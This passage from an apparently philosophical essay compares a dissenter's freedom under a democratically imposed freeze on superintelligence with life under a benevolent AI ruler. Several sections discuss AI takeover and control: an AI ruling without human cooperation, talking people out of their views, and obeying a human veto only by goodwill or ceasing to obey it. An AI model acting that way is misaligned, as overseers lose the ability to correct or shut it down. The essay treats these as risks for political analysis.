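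One objection is that a framework built from democratic theory was bound to reject a ruler that humans can't understand. Rost replies that the same framework gives mixed results for existing institutions, with central banks largely satisfying the accountability test. This shows that the framework isn't biased against every unelected expert, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because someone who judges rulers only by results could reject the tests that require understanding. Rost replies that people would still need an independent way to measure those results, and the AI might be the only one able to tell whether the measurements were reliable.

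A freeze agency with human staff could fail some of the same tests. MIRI's two-country council would do badly on accountability and non-domination. But these faults come from the council's rules, and governments could correct them by giving other states votes and adding independent courts, whereas a better voting rule wouldn't make a superintelligence easier to understand.

The two kinds of rule could also overlap. Rost suggests some limited tasks for a superintelligence, including monitoring existential risks and checking whether states comply with treaties. If governments used a superintelligence to enforce a freeze on engineering pathogens, a dissenting biologist could be subject to both the freeze and a machine she couldn't question.

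### The case that the positions are alike

The engineer could accept all of this and still say the difference is mostly theoretical for her. Her one vote among billions has almost no chance of changing the result. A benevolent AI that asked about her life and plans might take more account of them than a referendum would.

An AI ruler might also treat the dissenter better than a human majority would. A hostile majority could punish dissenters out of fear or resentment, and it would have to govern millions of cases with general rules. An AI without resentment could examine each project separately, let her continue the safe parts of her work, and find cures for patients in the meantime. If the majority kept its evidence secret, she might understand its reasons no better than the AI's.

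She could add that under an AI no human would rule another. A freeze puts some people in charge of others, and in many countries the people in charge would belong to groups that had mistreated hers. She might find it less humiliating to obey a machine that everyone had to obey. Pettit's eyeball test gives her some support, since humans under an impartial AI could still look each other in the eye, though none could look the AI in the eye.

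These are good reasons to prefer a benevolent AI to a vicious majority. They don't show that she would be equally free under a decent majority, or that anyone could know beforehand that the AI would be benevolent. Anyone choosing between the two would also have to consider that the AI might be indifferent, or kind only at first.

### The case that they differ

Although one vote rarely decides anything, dissenters can persuade other people. If 64 per cent of voters supported a freeze, its opponents could end it by changing the minds of a little over a fifth of those supporters. Under AI rule, even persuading every person on Earth would not end that rule unless the AI agreed.

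Voters can persuade one another partly because they can understand one another. An engineer can work out what frightens her neighbours and try to show them that a particular design is safe. They may be stubborn, but they can't predict every argument she will make. A superintelligence might know what she was going to say and how to talk her out of her view.

Human enforcers also need other people's cooperation. Inspectors can refuse orders, soldiers can change sides and taxpayers can stop paying. South Africa's apartheid government denied most of its people a vote for decades, yet strikes, protests and foreign pressure helped force it to negotiate. An AI that ran its own factories and weapons wouldn't need anyone's cooperation, so even an imposed freeze is likely to be easier to end than AI rule, at least while people enforce it.

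A freeze on superintelligence also leaves most of a dissenter's life unrestricted. A ruling AI might do so too, but it could take away the engineer's choice of home, religion or family at any time. The freeze agency could do that only by seizing powers that people had never given it.

This last difference doesn't help everyone. For a patient who needs a cure, one forbidden technology may matter more than all the freedoms she keeps, and repeal may come too late for her.

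### A freeze that never ends

A freeze with no end date can still leave dissenters with real influence if voters may repeal it. Suppose they vote on it every five years, with a 20 per cent chance of repeal each time. An engineer who is thirty when the freeze begins has a 79 per cent chance of seeing it end by sixty-five. If the chance of repeal at each vote is only 1 per cent, her chance of seeing it end by then falls to 7 per cent. She has the same rights in both cases, but they are unlikely to do her much good in the second.

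A freeze that nobody could repeal would be quite different. Suppose governments gave its enforcement to automated systems that nobody could switch off, perhaps because they feared that a later generation would be reckless. The voters who had adopted the freeze to prevent general AI rule would then have created a limited form of it, and they would be as unable to change the freeze as the people who had opposed it.

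### A minority that can never win

A dissenter who has lost every vote may still be able to win one. An engineer might lose for forty years because her neighbours keep hearing her arguments and rejecting them. She would be unlucky, and perhaps wrong, but a better argument or new evidence could change the result.

The dissenter's position is much worse if the majority won't listen to people like her, or if the law forbids her to publish evidence that might convince it. Counting her vote would then make little practical difference. The position of such a persistent minority already violates Christiano's idea of public equality, and it would probably fail Pettit's tough-luck test too, because the system would no longer force anyone to consider her claims.

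The majority could still be free under a freeze, since its members could repeal it whenever they wanted, but the coerced dissenter would not be free because the majority would be her master. A vote that can never affect anything would protect her from the majority no better than a benevolent AI's promise to listen would protect her from the AI.

Patients might escape the coerced dissenter's position more easily than engineers. Patients will probably always be a minority, but healthy voters have a reason to listen to them, because they know that they or their children could fall ill. Voters have less personal reason to listen to engineers, since few expect to become AI researchers.

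### An AI that accepts a human veto

If people could really overrule an AI or switch it off, it would no longer have final power over them and would be more like a very capable civil servant than a ruler. A dissenter might then have more influence over its decisions than over a freeze that two foreign governments imposed.

How safe people are depends largely on why the AI accepts the veto. If it could ignore the veto but chooses not to, people are relying on its goodwill, as they would under Pettit's virtuous dictator. They would be much safer if its design made resistance impossible, but Rost says nobody has demonstrated such a design for a superintelligence. Rost also allows that an AI might conclude that it should accept correction because it needs people's trust.

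The Roman general Cincinnatus shows that someone with great power may give it up voluntarily. He was appointed dictator in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days, and resigned. But he lived among people who expected him to step down and could have punished him if he hadn't.

Even a small yearly chance that an AI would stop accepting the veto would add up over time, as the chance of dictatorship does in Somin's example of a world government. Dissenters who lose a vote can try again at the next one, but people who lost control of a superintelligence might never regain it. A human freeze agency might also stop obeying its creators, though they would have a better chance of regaining control.

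People would also have to know when to use the veto. If they couldn't tell a harmful decision from a wise one they didn't understand, they might block useful decisions and allow dangerous ones. If only the US and Chinese governments held the veto, they would control the AI, and everyone else would be in much the same position as dissenters under a freeze those governments had imposed.

### When the difference disappears

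A dissenter has no more power over a technology freeze than humans would have over the rules of a benevolent AI if she couldn't change the freeze even with the help of everyone she might persuade. Losing a vote doesn't put her in that position, and neither does a freeze that lasts for the rest of her life, as long as her arguments could still have ended it. She may be in that position while the majority remains free, if the majority has permanently refused to consider her arguments. Everyone else is in it too once the enforcers can keep the freeze in place even after most people want it to end.

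Beyond that point, the dissenter may still be better off than under AI rule, because the freeze governs less of her life or because human rulers eventually die. But she can no longer object that AI rule would take away her control over this part of her life, because she has already lost it.
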